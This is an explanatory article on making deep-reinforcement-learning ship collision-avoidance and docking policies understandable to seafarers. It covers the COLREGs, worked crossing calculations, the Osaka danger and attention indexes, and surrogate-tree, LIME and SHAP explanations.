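# Explaining learned collision-avoidance policies to seafarers

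## Ship encounters, learned policies and what an explanation must do

A collision-avoidance policy is the part of an autonomous ship's software that decides how to steer when other ships come close. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained such policies with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error over many simulated voyages. The trained network takes in the positions and speeds of nearby ships and outputs a rudder or engine command without giving a reason. The officers supervising it, who were taught collision avoidance as a set of rules, must then decide whether to let the manoeuvre continue or take the controls. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) argue that learned policies cannot be used in real navigation until someone solves this problem.

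### The rules for two ships meeting

The rules are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, usually shortened to COLREGs. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is responsible for them. According to IMO's *COLREG* page, there are 41 rules, on matters from lookout to fog signals. Only a few cover how two powered ships in sight of each other should steer, and the US ocean agency NOAA publishes their full text.

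In a head-on encounter, two ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side (left to left). An officer who doubts whether an encounter is head-on must assume that it is.

In a crossing encounter, Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on her own starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. She is the give-way ship, and the other is the stand-on ship.

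Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking when she comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from the other ship's side. The overtaking ship must give way until she is finally past and clear, even if the angle between the two later looks like a crossing.

Rule 16 tells the give-way ship to act early and substantially. Rule 17 tells the stand-on ship to keep her course and speed. This is an active duty, because the other officer is planning around her. She may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not acting properly, and she must do so once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. In a crossing she should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on her own port side. In fog, when ships cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies instead and gives neither ship the right to stand on.

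Under Rule 8, an officer must take any avoiding action in ample time, and the action must lead to a safe passing distance. Any change of course or speed must be large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar", and the officer should avoid a succession of small alterations. Ships in an encounter often have no other contact, so a turn also serves as a message to the other ship. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that the sharp manoeuvre that communicates best is often not the best for saving energy, or even for reducing risk.

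None of these rules gives a number for "safe distance", "ample time" or "large enough". Officers interpret these terms using judgement and local practice, but programmers have to define them precisely. Larsen and colleagues trained a policy to follow Rules 14 to 16 but left out Rule 8 because it was particularly hard to quantify.

### A crossing worked through

Officers commonly judge an encounter by its closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which two ships will be nearest if both hold course and speed. The distance between them at that point is the DCPA, and the time until they reach it is the TCPA.

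Suppose own ship, the one being steered, heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship, the target, is 4 miles east and 5 miles north of own ship, heading west at 12 knots. Relative to own ship, the target moves west at 12 knots and also south at 12 knots, because own ship is moving north at that speed. After *t* hours, the target is 4 − 12*t* miles to the east and 5 − 12*t* miles to the north. The distance is smallest when *t* is 0.375 hours, so the TCPA is 22.5 minutes. The target is then half a mile west and half a mile north of own ship, so the DCPA is about 0.7 miles. The target crosses own ship's bow two and a half minutes before this, one mile ahead.

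An officer would take action in this encounter. The target bears 39 degrees on the starboard bow at the start and still 34 degrees ten minutes later. Under Rule 7, the officer must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing does not appreciably change, or if there is any doubt. Own ship has the target to starboard, so she gives way, usually with an early, large turn to starboard that takes her astern of the target.

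The table compares that turn with some alternatives. It assumes that own ship alters course at once and holds the new heading, and that the target stands on.

| Own ship's alteration | DCPA (miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Which ship passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 22.5 | Target |
| 5° to starboard | 1.0 | 21.5 | Target |
| 45° to starboard | 3.1 | 15 | Target |
| 45° to port | 1.8 | 40 | Own ship |

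A five-degree turn to starboard increases the passing distance, but the target's officer might easily miss it. A 45-degree turn is hard to miss, and at night the officer would see own ship's red port light instead of its green starboard light. The turn to port also more than doubles the original DCPA, so distance alone would not rule it out, but it takes own ship across the target's bow, which own ship should avoid under Rule 15.

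### How reinforcement learning produces a rudder order

Reinforcement learning divides an encounter like this one into short steps. At each step, the learner receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the situation, and takes an action. A formula written by the designers then scores the result with a single number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward.

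Yoshioka and Hashimoto's setup is typical. Their simulated ship has to reach a waypoint 46.3 km to the north while up to six other ships cross her path. Every five seconds the policy sets the rudder between 5 degrees to port and 5 degrees to starboard. The observation contains three numbers about the waypoint and ten about each target, including her relative position, bearing and velocity, the DCPA and the TCPA. In the crossing above, the network would receive a distance of 6.4 miles, a bearing of 39 degrees, a DCPA of 0.7 miles, a TCPA of 1,350 seconds and a few similar figures for the target, along with the values of the same quantities at the four previous steps.

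The reward has two main parts. Own ship receives up to 0.2 per step for pointing at the waypoint, plus a small bonus for turning back towards it when no target is close. It loses reward whenever a target enters its ship domain, an area around it that others should stay out of. For own ship, which is 340 metres long, the domain reaches about 2.2 km ahead, 1.1 km to starboard, and a little over 500 metres to port and astern. A danger value rises from zero at the edge of this area to one at own ship's position. The penalty per step is 0.5 plus the danger value while the danger is growing, and 0.1 plus half the danger value while it is steady or falling.

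What the policy must maximise is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

*R* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number slightly below one. If γ were 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away (a little over eight minutes) would count for about 37 per cent of its full value. In the worked example, if own ship holds her course, the target enters the domain after about 19 minutes, or more than 230 steps, so the penalty would count for roughly a tenth of its full value.

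The learner has to estimate this sum when it acts, because the sum depends on future rewards. The Q-value is the estimated total future reward after taking a given action in a given situation, and a neural network called the critic learns to produce it. After every step, the training program compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation. It then slightly adjusts the critic's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Over many voyages, a target inside the domain at minute 19 lowers the Q-value of holding course at minute 18, then at minute 17, until holding course has a low Q-value while the target is still miles away.

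A second network, the actor, chooses the rudder angle. During training, the program gradually adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high Q-values. Yoshioka and Hashimoto add terms that discourage large rudder angles and abrupt changes between steps, which keep the ship on a straight course when turning would gain nothing. After training, the actor can steer without the critic. This arrangement is one of several in reinforcement learning, but it is common in this field, and it lets researchers inspect the critic as well as the actor when they look for reasons.

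### Why the network holds no rule

In the worked example, an officer would explain the turn by saying, "The other ship is on my starboard side, so I give way." Nothing inside the actor corresponds to that sentence. The network multiplies the observation by learned weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this over several layers to produce one number. It represents starboard and port only as the sign of a bearing or a coordinate, and its inputs do not include the role of give-way ship.

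The sentence did not enter through the reward either, because the reward in this case has no COLREGs term. Holding course brings a penalty of more than twice the maximum heading reward for each step inside the domain with danger growing. A 5-degree turn to starboard keeps the target out of the domain and loses about 0.001 of heading reward per step. A 45-degree turn also keeps the target out, but loses about 0.05 per step. The loss is the same to port as to starboard. Of the four options in the table, the 5-degree turn scores best, although it is the kind of alteration that Rule 8 exists to prevent. These figures follow from the formula and a simplified turn. A trained network may behave differently, but any tendency towards a bold, legible manoeuvre would have to come from something other than this reward.

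A policy trained this way could still appear to follow the collision rules. The domain is twice as wide to starboard as to port, so a target can pass closer down the port side without penalty, which favours turning to starboard. An observer who saw own ship turn to starboard in repeated crossings might conclude that the policy had learned Rule 15, when the shape of the domain had caused the turns.

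Many designers write parts of the COLREGs into the reward or into limits on the permitted actions. This changes what the network learns to do, perhaps greatly, but the learned policy is still a set of weights. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation (2026)*, a preprint, contrasts learned policies with older planners based on search, geometry or optimisation, whose structure and constraints are explicit. A programmer can point to the line of code that made such a planner turn. The reward for a learned policy explains why training favoured some behaviour in general, but designers cannot tell from it why the rudder moved at a particular moment.

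### Seeing, intending and explaining

An officer who sees own ship begin to turn may want to know whether the system has detected the fishing boat behind the target, where own ship will be in ten minutes, or why the ship is turning at all. These questions need different kinds of answer.

Transparency means showing what the system has detected, what it predicts and what it plans to do, without explaining why it chose the action. For example, a chart display is transparent if it marks each detected ship with her DCPA and TCPA and draws own ship's planned track. Transparency supports situation awareness, which *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) defines as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting them into the near future. A learned policy that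 sets the rudder every five seconds has no planned track to draw, so someone has to simulate its future actions, using an assumption about how the other ships will move.

In the narrower sense, an explanation answers the question why. Often the officer has an alternative in mind and wants to know, for example, why the ship is turning to starboard rather than slowing down. The answer is a contrastive explanation, and the rejected manoeuvre is its foil. Zhang and colleagues treat explainable AI and automation transparency as the same thing, and much of the maritime literature uses the terms just as loosely. The distinction is worth keeping for learned policies because transparency is much easier to provide than an explanation. A display can copy the detected ships from the network's input and the rudder order from its output, but it can't copy the reason for the order, because none is stored.

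As a result, an explanation can be convincing but wrong. Suppose own ship turns 45 degrees to starboard in the worked example, and the display reads "Target crossing from starboard, giving way under Rule 15". Most officers would accept that at once, since they would have said the same themselves. If the policy was trained with the reward described above, the message would not be faithful. A faithful explanation names what determined the action, and Rule 15 had no part in training this policy or computing its rudder order.

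The error matters in the next encounter. If the target were 4 miles west instead of east and heading east, with all else unchanged, own ship would be the stand-on ship, and an officer who believed the message would expect her to keep her course. But the target would again cross a mile ahead, inside the domain, so the reward would again favour a turn. The officer would have trusted the system because of a reason that led them to predict the wrong manoeuvre.

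Fidelity is a different measure and is much easier to obtain. Some researchers explain a policy by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then using the surrogate's reasons as the explanation. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the policy's. A surrogate containing the single rule "if a target crosses from starboard, turn to starboard" might match the policy above almost perfectly on a test set made up of crossings from starboard, and still give the wrong reason. Low fidelity is in one way more informative, because if the surrogate would have steered differently, its reasons do little to explain the manoeuvre.

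A useful explanation has to be faithful to the policy, but also short enough and close enough to the officer's own terms to help with a decision. A printout of every weight in the actor would leave nothing out, but no officer could use it.

### Who is asking, and how long they have

The supervisor may be the watch officer on the bridge, the master, or a remote operator in a control centre ashore. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and steps in only when needed. Explanations matter most in remote supervision, since the operator has to judge manoeuvres chosen by someone or something else. Under IMO's new code for autonomous ships, which is not yet mandatory, the master remains responsible and must be able to intervene even from ashore, according to DNV's *What IMO's MASS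 Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*.

Conventional ships give some idea of the time available, because a master called from a cabin also takes over a situation that developed without him. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners about such calls. The masters said that in emergencies they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, though a few said as many as ten. They estimated that they had about eight minutes in total during their most stressful call. In the worked example the ships close at 17 knots, so they would get almost a mile closer while a master spent three minutes getting oriented.

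Those are recollections from a small sample, and some of the time was spent climbing stairs, which a remote operator would not have to do. The masters' views of their sources of information may apply better to remote operators. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 rated the handover from the watch officer as effective, and 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. A remote operator taking over from an autonomous ship may have only the messages.

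The margin can also be far smaller than eight minutes. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 navigators and gamers supervised simulated ships and had a critical window of either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Performance was worse with the shorter window, with three ships to watch instead of one, and without a decision-support system. Neither group outperformed the other.

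## The Osaka system: a danger score and an attention weight for every ship

A supervisor with several ships on the display and a minute or less to decide first needs to know which ships the policy is reacting to. Yoshioka and Hashimoto, at Osaka Metropolitan University, designed a policy whose networks provide part of this information as they run. For every target ship, the critic produces a danger score and the actor produces an attention weight. The system uses both numbers to calculate an index every five seconds. Yoshioka and Hashimoto call this index the behavioural intention towards that ship, although the networks contain nothing like a plan.

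The method appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and in the journal *Applied Ocean Research* in February 2025, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025). The formula for the intention changed between the preprint and the later accounts, which affects what an officer could conclude from a high or low value.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto built the explanation into the networks because they saw drawbacks in analysing a finished network from outside. Some methods repeatedly change or remove parts of the input and record how the output shifts, which in their view takes too much computing for live use. Others trace signals through the network's layers and produce results that people find hard to interpret. The Osaka indexes need only a few extra runs of a small network, so a display could update them in real time.

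### The simulated voyages

The system learns with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous outputs such as a rudder angle. DDPG keeps slowly updated copies of the actor and the critic, and trains the critic on estimates from these copies. If the critic learned from its own latest estimates, it could oscillate or diverge.

Each simulated voyage has zero to six target ships, moving at 8 to 12 knots. For each target, the simulator picks a moment 10 to 30 minutes ahead and calculates where the target must start to collide with own ship at that moment. It then shifts the target's position by up to 1 km north or south and up to 1 km east or west, and its course by up to 30 degrees, so that some targets would hit own ship and others would pass at varying distances. In the procedure as printed, target courses before the shift are at most 150 degrees either side of own ship's,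 so nearly opposite courses, the head-on encounters of Rule 14, should be rare in training.

A voyage lasts 240 steps of five seconds, or 20 minutes. Own ship would have to make about 75 knots to reach the waypoint in that time, so the waypoint only sets a heading to return to. Training ran for 10 million steps. If each was one simulator step, the policy trained on about 42,000 voyages, or 19 months of continuous sailing.

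Own ship's only control is the rudder. A standard formula, Nomoto's model, converts the rudder angle δ into a rate of turn *r*:

*T* · d*r*/d*t* + *r* = *K*δ

*K* sets how fast the ship eventually turns at a given rudder angle, and *T* sets how long it takes to reach that rate. The policy cannot change speed, so an officer cannot learn from the scores why the ship did not slow down.

Training used a discount rate of 0.98, so a penalty counts for 78 per cent of its full value when it is one minute away, 30 per cent at five minutes and 9 per cent at ten. At the start of the crossing worked through earlier, the penalty is 19 minutes away and would count for about 1 per cent. The reward therefore gives the policy little incentive to act in "ample time", as Rule 8 requires.

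### How near counts as dangerous

The simulator calculates the danger value, on which the penalty for entering the ship domain depends, from the target's position relative to own ship:

danger = 1 − √((*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)²)

Here *x* is the target's distance to the side and *y* is her distance ahead or astern. The ship domain's reach to the side is *a*, which is 1.088 km to starboard and 0.544 km to port. Its reach lengthwise is *b*, which is 2.176 km ahead and 0.544 km astern.

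For a target 0.5 km to starboard and 1 km ahead, dividing each distance by the reach of the domain in that direction gives 0.46 for both. The squares add up to 0.42, the square root of that is 0.65, and the danger value is 0.35. If the same target were 0.5 km to port, the sideways figure would rise to 0.92 and the square root to 1.03. The target would be just outside the domain, so the danger value would be zero.

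| Target's position | Danger value |
|---|---|
| 1 km ahead, 0.5 km to starboard | 0.35 |
| 1 km ahead, 0.5 km to port | 0 |
| 1 km dead ahead | 0.54 |
| 0.5 km to starboard, abeam | 0.54 |
| 0.5 km to port, abeam | 0.08 |

The danger value does not depend on the target's course or speed. These affect the reward only through a comparison of the danger value with its value at the previous step. At a danger value of 0.35, own ship loses 0.85 per step while the danger is growing and 0.275 while it is falling.

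A later poster, Yoshioka's *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発* ("Developing an explainable AI for collision avoidance"), changes these formulas slightly. It sets the danger value to zero outside the domain, where the preprint's formula would go negative. It also applies the heavier penalty to decreases in danger, which is probably a misprint, since it would penalize own ship more for escaping than for closing in.

No version of the reward includes a collision regulation, so a faithful explanation of a turn to starboard would be that it reduced the expected penalty from the crossing ship by more than it reduced the heading reward. "I gave way under Rule 15" would be more familiar to seafarers, but it would not be the policy's actual reason for turning.

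### A critic with one term per ship

An ordinary critic takes in the whole situation and returns a single Q-value. If the value is low, nobody can tell which ship is responsible. Yoshioka and Hashimoto replaced this critic with a sum:

*Q* = *Q*(waypoint) + *Q*(ship 1) + *Q*(ship 2) + …

Every term depends on the rudder order under consideration and on only one other set of data. One small network receives the data for the waypoint. Another receives the data for a single target, and the program runs it once for each target, so the number of ships can vary. This second network outputs the danger score, which is normally negative. A more negative score means more danger.

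The training program compares the sum of these networks' estimates with the combined reward and adjusts both networks, without giving either a separate reward. They learn different parts of the reward because the waypoint network has no ships in its input, so it cannot lower its estimate when a ship approaches. Voyages without other ships also help, since the waypoint network's estimate must then account for the whole reward.

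The preprint plots each target's track relative to own ship and colours it by the score. The score is worst when a target is near the domain and closing, which any officer would accept as dangerous. The colours could still mislead an officer who took them for a measure of collision risk.

One reason is that the score covers all the reward lost because of a ship, including reward lost through slower progress. If a target forces own ship to sail 45 degrees off her heading for 100 steps, the reward formula gives a loss of about 2.1 after discounting, roughly the same as for four steps just inside the domain with the danger growing. The waypoint network receives no data on the target, so this loss tends to end up in the target's score. A ship that is only in the way can therefore get a score similar to that of a slightly dangerous one.

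A more serious problem is that a Q-value estimates what will happen if own ship takes this rudder order now and follows the policy afterwards, whereas the DCPA is calculated as if neither ship turns. If the policy reliably turns away in time, a target on an exact collision course, with a DCPA of zero, may have a danger score near zero. The short horizon set by the discount rate also pushes distant ships' scores towards zero.

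An officer looking at a faintly coloured target could not tell whether it will pass clear or whether the policy will have to turn the ship to avoid it in five minutes. The officer has nothing to supervise if the target will pass clear, but if a turn will be needed, the officer might want to act now and would certainly want to know that the ship's safety depends on that future turn.

### Attention weights in the actor

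The actor has to produce one rudder order from a varying number of ships. It first passes each ship's data through an encoder, a small network that converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers called features. The simpler of the preprint's two actors then adds up the features of all the ships and the waypoint, and a final network turns the total into a rudder angle.

The other actor replaces the plain sum over ships with a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. An attention network compares each ship with every ship present and adds up the results to give her a raw score *z*. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into weights:

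weight of ship *i* = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*z*₁) + *e*^(*z*₂) + …)

The weights are always positive and add up to one. Two ships with raw scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Raw scores of −5 and −7 give the same weights, because only the difference between the scores matters. A lone ship always has a weight of 1, whether she is on a collision course or sailing away.

Attention had already been used in ship collision avoidance. Yoshioka and Hashimoto cite a 2022 *Ocean Engineering* paper by Jiang, An and colleagues on what its title calls a "human-like" avoidance method with attention-based deep reinforcement learning. The Osaka system also uses the attention weights as part of the explanation.

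The attention weights are appealing for that purpose because they are part of the network that steers. If a ship's weight is close to zero, her features contribute little to the average and so have little direct effect on the actor's order. She may still affect the order through the other ships' weights, because the attention network compares every pair.

A high weight is harder to interpret. The weight multiplies the ship's features, so a ship with a high weight may still have little effect on the rudder if its features are close to zero or the final network barely responds to them. Training adjusts the weights, like all the actor's other numbers, only to improve the rudder orders. The training objective has no term for how well the weights reflect each ship's true influence.

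### One encounter, step by step

The preprint applies these measures to simulated encounters at different levels of congestion. In the encounters it plots, no target enters own ship's domain. The preprint reports no collision rate over a larger number of voyages, so the plots show that the policy can avoid ships but not how often it fails.

The paper follows one of the encounters in detail, beginning with a measure that uses only the critic. At any moment, the critic can score both the actual rudder order and the rudder amidships (straight ahead). Yoshioka and Hashimoto call the difference between the two scores a priority. They conclude that the ship is turning to get back on her heading if the order raises the waypoint term, and to avoid another ship if it raises the ship terms. They use the rudder amidships as the baseline because training discourages rudder movements that gain nothing.

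At 600 seconds own ship turns to starboard, and the priority for avoidance rises. At 750 seconds she turns to port, and the priority for the waypoint rises while that for avoidance falls. They interpret this as the ship returning to her heading even though doing so somewhat increases the danger from the other ships. This is useful for a supervisor to know, because a turn back towards traffic might prompt an officer to take control.

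The comparison is only between two rudder angles, each held for five seconds, with the policy steering afterwards in both cases. An officer who asks why the ship is turning is usually thinking of whole manoeuvres, such as a bold turn to starboard or a steady course for the next ten minutes, so a difference between two brief rudder orders does not answer the question.

In the same encounter, the largest attention weight first falls on a ship to port, then moves to a ship crossing from starboard, which own ship avoids. After own ship has passed both, nearly all the weight falls on an overtaking ship to port, although no risk of collision remains. This happens because the weights must add up to one, so they have to fall on some ship even when none poses a risk. Yoshioka and Hashimoto also conclude that attention values alone do not amount to an intention.

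The researchers' remedy in the preprint is to multiply each ship's attention weight by her danger score. The resulting index is close to zero for a harmless ship, however large her weight. In the detailed encounter, the index falls for a ship on own ship's port quarter, and they conclude that she played no part in the decision.

They also compared this index with the priorities throughout the encounter. The two measures behave similarly around 600 seconds but diverge between 200 and 500 seconds. During those five minutes, an officer would get a different account of the ship's behaviour depending on which measure the display used. The preprint does not establish which is right. Yoshioka and Hashimoto write that further evaluation needs experts' help, and that they hope to combine the two measures in one model.

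### The later index

The later accounts use a different formula. Osaka Metropolitan University's *船同士の衝突を回避する自動運転システムを開発* (2025), the Japanese press release on the journal paper, describes the intention as the attention weight multiplied by the change in danger caused by the chosen action. Yoshioka's poster, which lists the journal paper among its publications, gives the full formula, in which the change is the ship's score for the chosen rudder order minus its score for the worst available rudder order.

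This fixes a weakness in the preprint's index, which measures how dangerous a ship is and how much attention weight she has, but not whether the turn affects that danger. A ship could have a high index even if the rudder order made no difference to the danger she posed, whereas the later index would be zero.

It also introduces a new weakness. No rudder order can score lower than the worst one, so the later index can never be negative, and so it cannot show when a turn to avoid one target brings own ship closer to another.

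The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference, and the gaps between them are exaggerated for clarity. One target is crossing from starboard and another is overtaking to starboard. The critic scores three possible rudder orders for each target. If we ignore the waypoint, starboard rudder has the best total, −7, and the actor chooses it.

| | Crossing ship | Overtaking ship |
|---|---|---|
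| Score for port rudder | −9 | −6 |
| Score for rudder amidships | −8 | −2 |
| Score for starboard rudder (chosen) | −3 | −4 |
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Priority (chosen minus amidships) | +5 | −2 |
| Preprint's index (score × weight) | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Later index (weight × gain over worst) | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The turn makes the overtaking ship more dangerous than if own ship had gone straight on, so her priority is −2. Her score on the later index is 0.6, which an officer would naturally read as a mild intention to avoid her, but it is positive only because turning to port would have been even worse.

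The same thing happens when own ship is not turning. With the rudder amidships, every target that own ship could have turned towards gets a positive index if its weight is noticeable. The policy gets credit for not making a turn that no officer would have considered. Subtracting the score for the rudder amidships, as the preprint does for its priorities, would avoid this, and the result could be negative.

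### What would appear on the screen

The published figures show the explanation as two plots side by side, one colouring each target by danger and the other by intention. The press release and the poster both describe an example with two targets ahead, one crossing from starboard and one oncoming. The danger plot marks both ships, the intention plot mainly marks the crossing one, and own ship turns to starboard. Yoshioka interprets this as a policy that treated both ships as a danger and turned because of the crossing one.

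An officer could read the two plots at a glance, and together they are more informative than either alone. In the intention plot, a harmless ship would look faint, but so would a dangerous ship that the policy is doing nothing about. The danger plot makes the dangerous ship easy to spot, because it is marked there, on the left, and faint in the intention plot on the right. A supervisor with little time might do well to look for that pattern first.

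The plots identify a ship but do not give a reason. Most officers who saw the crossing ship highlighted and own ship turning to starboard would assume that Rule 15 was the reason, and this assumption would mislead them just as a text message citing the rule would.

The display is even less useful with only one target. In the worked crossing, the target's attention weight would be 1 throughout, and the preprint's index would repeat the danger score. The officer already knows which ship own ship is turning for, but might want to know why the turn is to starboard, why it is happening now and why it is this large. The plots don't show any of these reasons.

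### Does the critic speak for the actor?

The danger scores come from the critic, but the actor controls the rudder, and its order can differ from the one the critic scores highest. The training terms that favour small, smooth rudder movements can cause this difference. The actor may also not have learned to handle some situations well, particularly those that were rare in training.

When the actor and critic disagree, the critic's scores favor a different rudder angle from the one that steered the ship. The program could easily check for this on board. At each step, it could use the critic to score every whole degree of rudder from 5 to port to 5 to starboard, and compare the best of these 11 angles with the actor's order. If the critic's best angle was to port and the actor's order was to starboard, the display could withhold the explanation. The preprint does not report how often the two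 networks agree.

The scores and weights may also be less reliable in crowded waters. The actor and critic accept any number of ships but were trained with at most six. With ten ships in range, the display would still show ten scores and ten weights, and they would look as certain as they do with fewer ships.

Even if the actor and critic agree, the attention weights may not identify the ship that caused a turn. To find out, someone would have to change or remove a ship's data and see whether the rudder order changes. Researchers have run this kind of test on attention in other networks.

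### Two ships that are dangerous only together

A critic that adds up one score per ship cannot learn to account for dangers that exist only because two ships are present at once. Each ship's score depends only on her own data, so it stays the same whether or not other ships are near her.

Suppose ship A is crossing from starboard, far enough away for own ship to hold course now and turn to starboard in a few minutes. Ship B is coming up slowly on own ship's starboard side and will pass clear if own ship holds course. Either ship alone is harmless, but if both are present, B will occupy the water to starboard when own ship needs it to avoid A. The safe choice is then to turn at once, before B draws level.

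The values in this example are invented. Holding course is worth 0 if only one of the ships is present and −10 if both are. Turning at once is worth −1 in every case because it loses heading reward. The waypoint term can account for that −1, so only the values for holding course are a problem. The critic would have to assign A and B scores that are each 0 but add up to −10, which is impossible.

Training would settle on a compromise that makes the squared errors as small as possible. The compromise depends on how often each situation occurs.

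| Ships present | Correct value of holding course | Learned value if all three cases are equally common | Learned value if both ships are present in 2 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −3.3 | −0.4 |
| B only | 0 | −3.3 | −0.4 |
| A and B | −10 | −6.7 | −0.8 |

If the three cases are equally common, the critic rates each ship as dangerous even when that ship is alone. Turning at once (−1) then looks better than holding course, so the policy makes unnecessary turns, which are inefficient but safe, and the display shows an apparent reason for them.

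The result is worse if the two ships seldom occur together. With both present, the critic assigns holding course a value of −0.8, slightly better than turning at once, which pushes the policy towards holding course into the trap. The danger plot shows both ships as almost harmless.

The actor cannot be relied on to correct this, because it learns which orders are good only from the critic, and the critic's scores contain nothing about the pair. This is so even though the actor's attention network compares ships in pairs and its final network could in principle respond to a combination.

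In this example, the policy held course because its critic rated both targets as harmless. The officer would see those ratings, so the explanation is faithful even though the manoeuvre is wrong. The display could help an officer here only if they noticed that the gap to starboard was closing and distrusted the faint colours. An officer who had learned to rely on those colours would be worse off than one without them.

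It is unclear how often this matters at sea. The preprint's encounters include several ships at once, and own ship kept her domain clear in the encounters that the preprint plots. The example shows only that good scores for individual ships do not guarantee a good score for the group. Such combinations are most likely in congested waters, where Yoshioka and Hashimoto hope that learned policies will do better than fixed rules.

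### What mariners have and have not judged

The preprint concludes that seafarers on board can understand the system, but it reports no test with seafarers. The English press release has "raises trust" in its title but reports no measurement of trust. It quotes Hashimoto as saying, "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers". The release also names ClassNK, the Japanese ship classification society, as a partner.

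Yoshioka's poster is more cautious. It lists as future work an evaluation by qualified mariners to check whether the calculated intentions are valid, and the results would be used to improve the reward and the policy. Such a study would need care, because mariners can judge whether an intention seems sensible but not whether it caused the policy's rudder command. They could approve of an index just because it matches what they would have done themselves.

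Hashimoto had involved mariners in an earlier project on an AI steering system for coastal ships. Kobe University's report *人工知能をコア技術とする内航船の操船支援システム開発* (2021) describes trials in a full-mission bridge simulator. Former captains and the crew of the training ship *Fukae Maru* gave feedback on how the system handled the ship. That system used a different learning method, and the trials did not test any explanation of its steering.

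Since the journal paper, the group has also worked on imitating captains directly. One reason, given in the outline of the research grant behind the Osaka system, KAKEN's *模倣学習による航路プランナーの開発と評価* ("Developing and evaluating a route planner based on imitation learning"), is that it is difficult to design a reward that reproduces the flexible judgement of skilled ship handlers. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes a route planner from the same group that learns from the routes of experienced captains in Japan's Seto Inland Sea. Yoshioka and Hashimoto co-wrote the paper on this planner, published in *Ocean Engineering* in April 2026.

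If a route resembles one a captain would choose, an officer may find it familiar and feel less need to ask about it. But the resemblance does not explain why the planner chose that route. The paper's title describes the planner as balancing safety, efficiency and rule compliance "implicitly", so an officer who wanted the reason would again need another way to find out.

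## Imitating the policy with a tree: the Trondheim docking agent and later work

The Osaka indexes come from networks designed to produce them. For a policy built without such networks, researchers can use a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the policy. At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) used a decision tree as the surrogate in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*. They designed one display of the tree's output for developers and another for seafarers.

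The Trondheim agent docks a vessel in a simulated harbour, avoiding the quays and other edges. The harbour has no traffic and the agent was trained without the COLREGs, so the work cannot show how officers would respond to a reason for giving way. The method would still suit any policy that turns a fixed list of numbers into commands, including one that avoids ships.

### The docking policy

Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained the policy for her 2020 master's thesis, in a simulation based on Trondheim harbour. The policy brings the vessel to a berth from up to 400 metres away.

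The policy has nine inputs. Three give the berth's distance ahead of the vessel, its distance to the side, and the difference between the vessel's heading and the heading needed at the berth. Three more are the vessel's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and the last records whether the vessel has touched anything.

The policy's five outputs control three thrusters. They set the force and angle of each of the two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which can rotate, and the force of a tunnel thruster, which pushes the bow sideways. Many combinations of these commands produce the same motion, so a single command can mean little by itself. For instance, a thruster's angle has no effect when its force is zero.

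Rørvik trained the docking agent for about six million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the training program samples actions with some randomness, makes those that turn out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO's critic estimates the future reward of a situation as a whole, not of each action, so it cannot directly compare two thruster commands the way the Osaka critic compares two rudder orders.

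The agent receives a reward for being close to the berth and, near it, for having the right heading. Touching an obstacle brings a penalty of 600. Because the quay is an obstacle, the penalties for going near obstacles at first kept the vessel away from its berth. The reward therefore also includes a term for moving closer to the berth. The policy is also hard to explain because the quay is both berth and obstacle.

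### What LIME and SHAP offered

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applies two general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP, to a docking policy and compares them with a tree. All three produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to a command.

LIME explains the network's output for one situation at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the situation, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients indicate which inputs matter in that situation.

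SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It measures how the output changes when an input is added to various combinations of the others, then averages those changes. Nine inputs have 512 possible combinations. A network cannot run with an input missing, so the program substitutes values from other situations. With 100 sets of substitute values per combination, one complete explanation would take about 51,000 runs of the network. Practical versions use only a sample of the combinations, but SHAP still requires a lot of computation.

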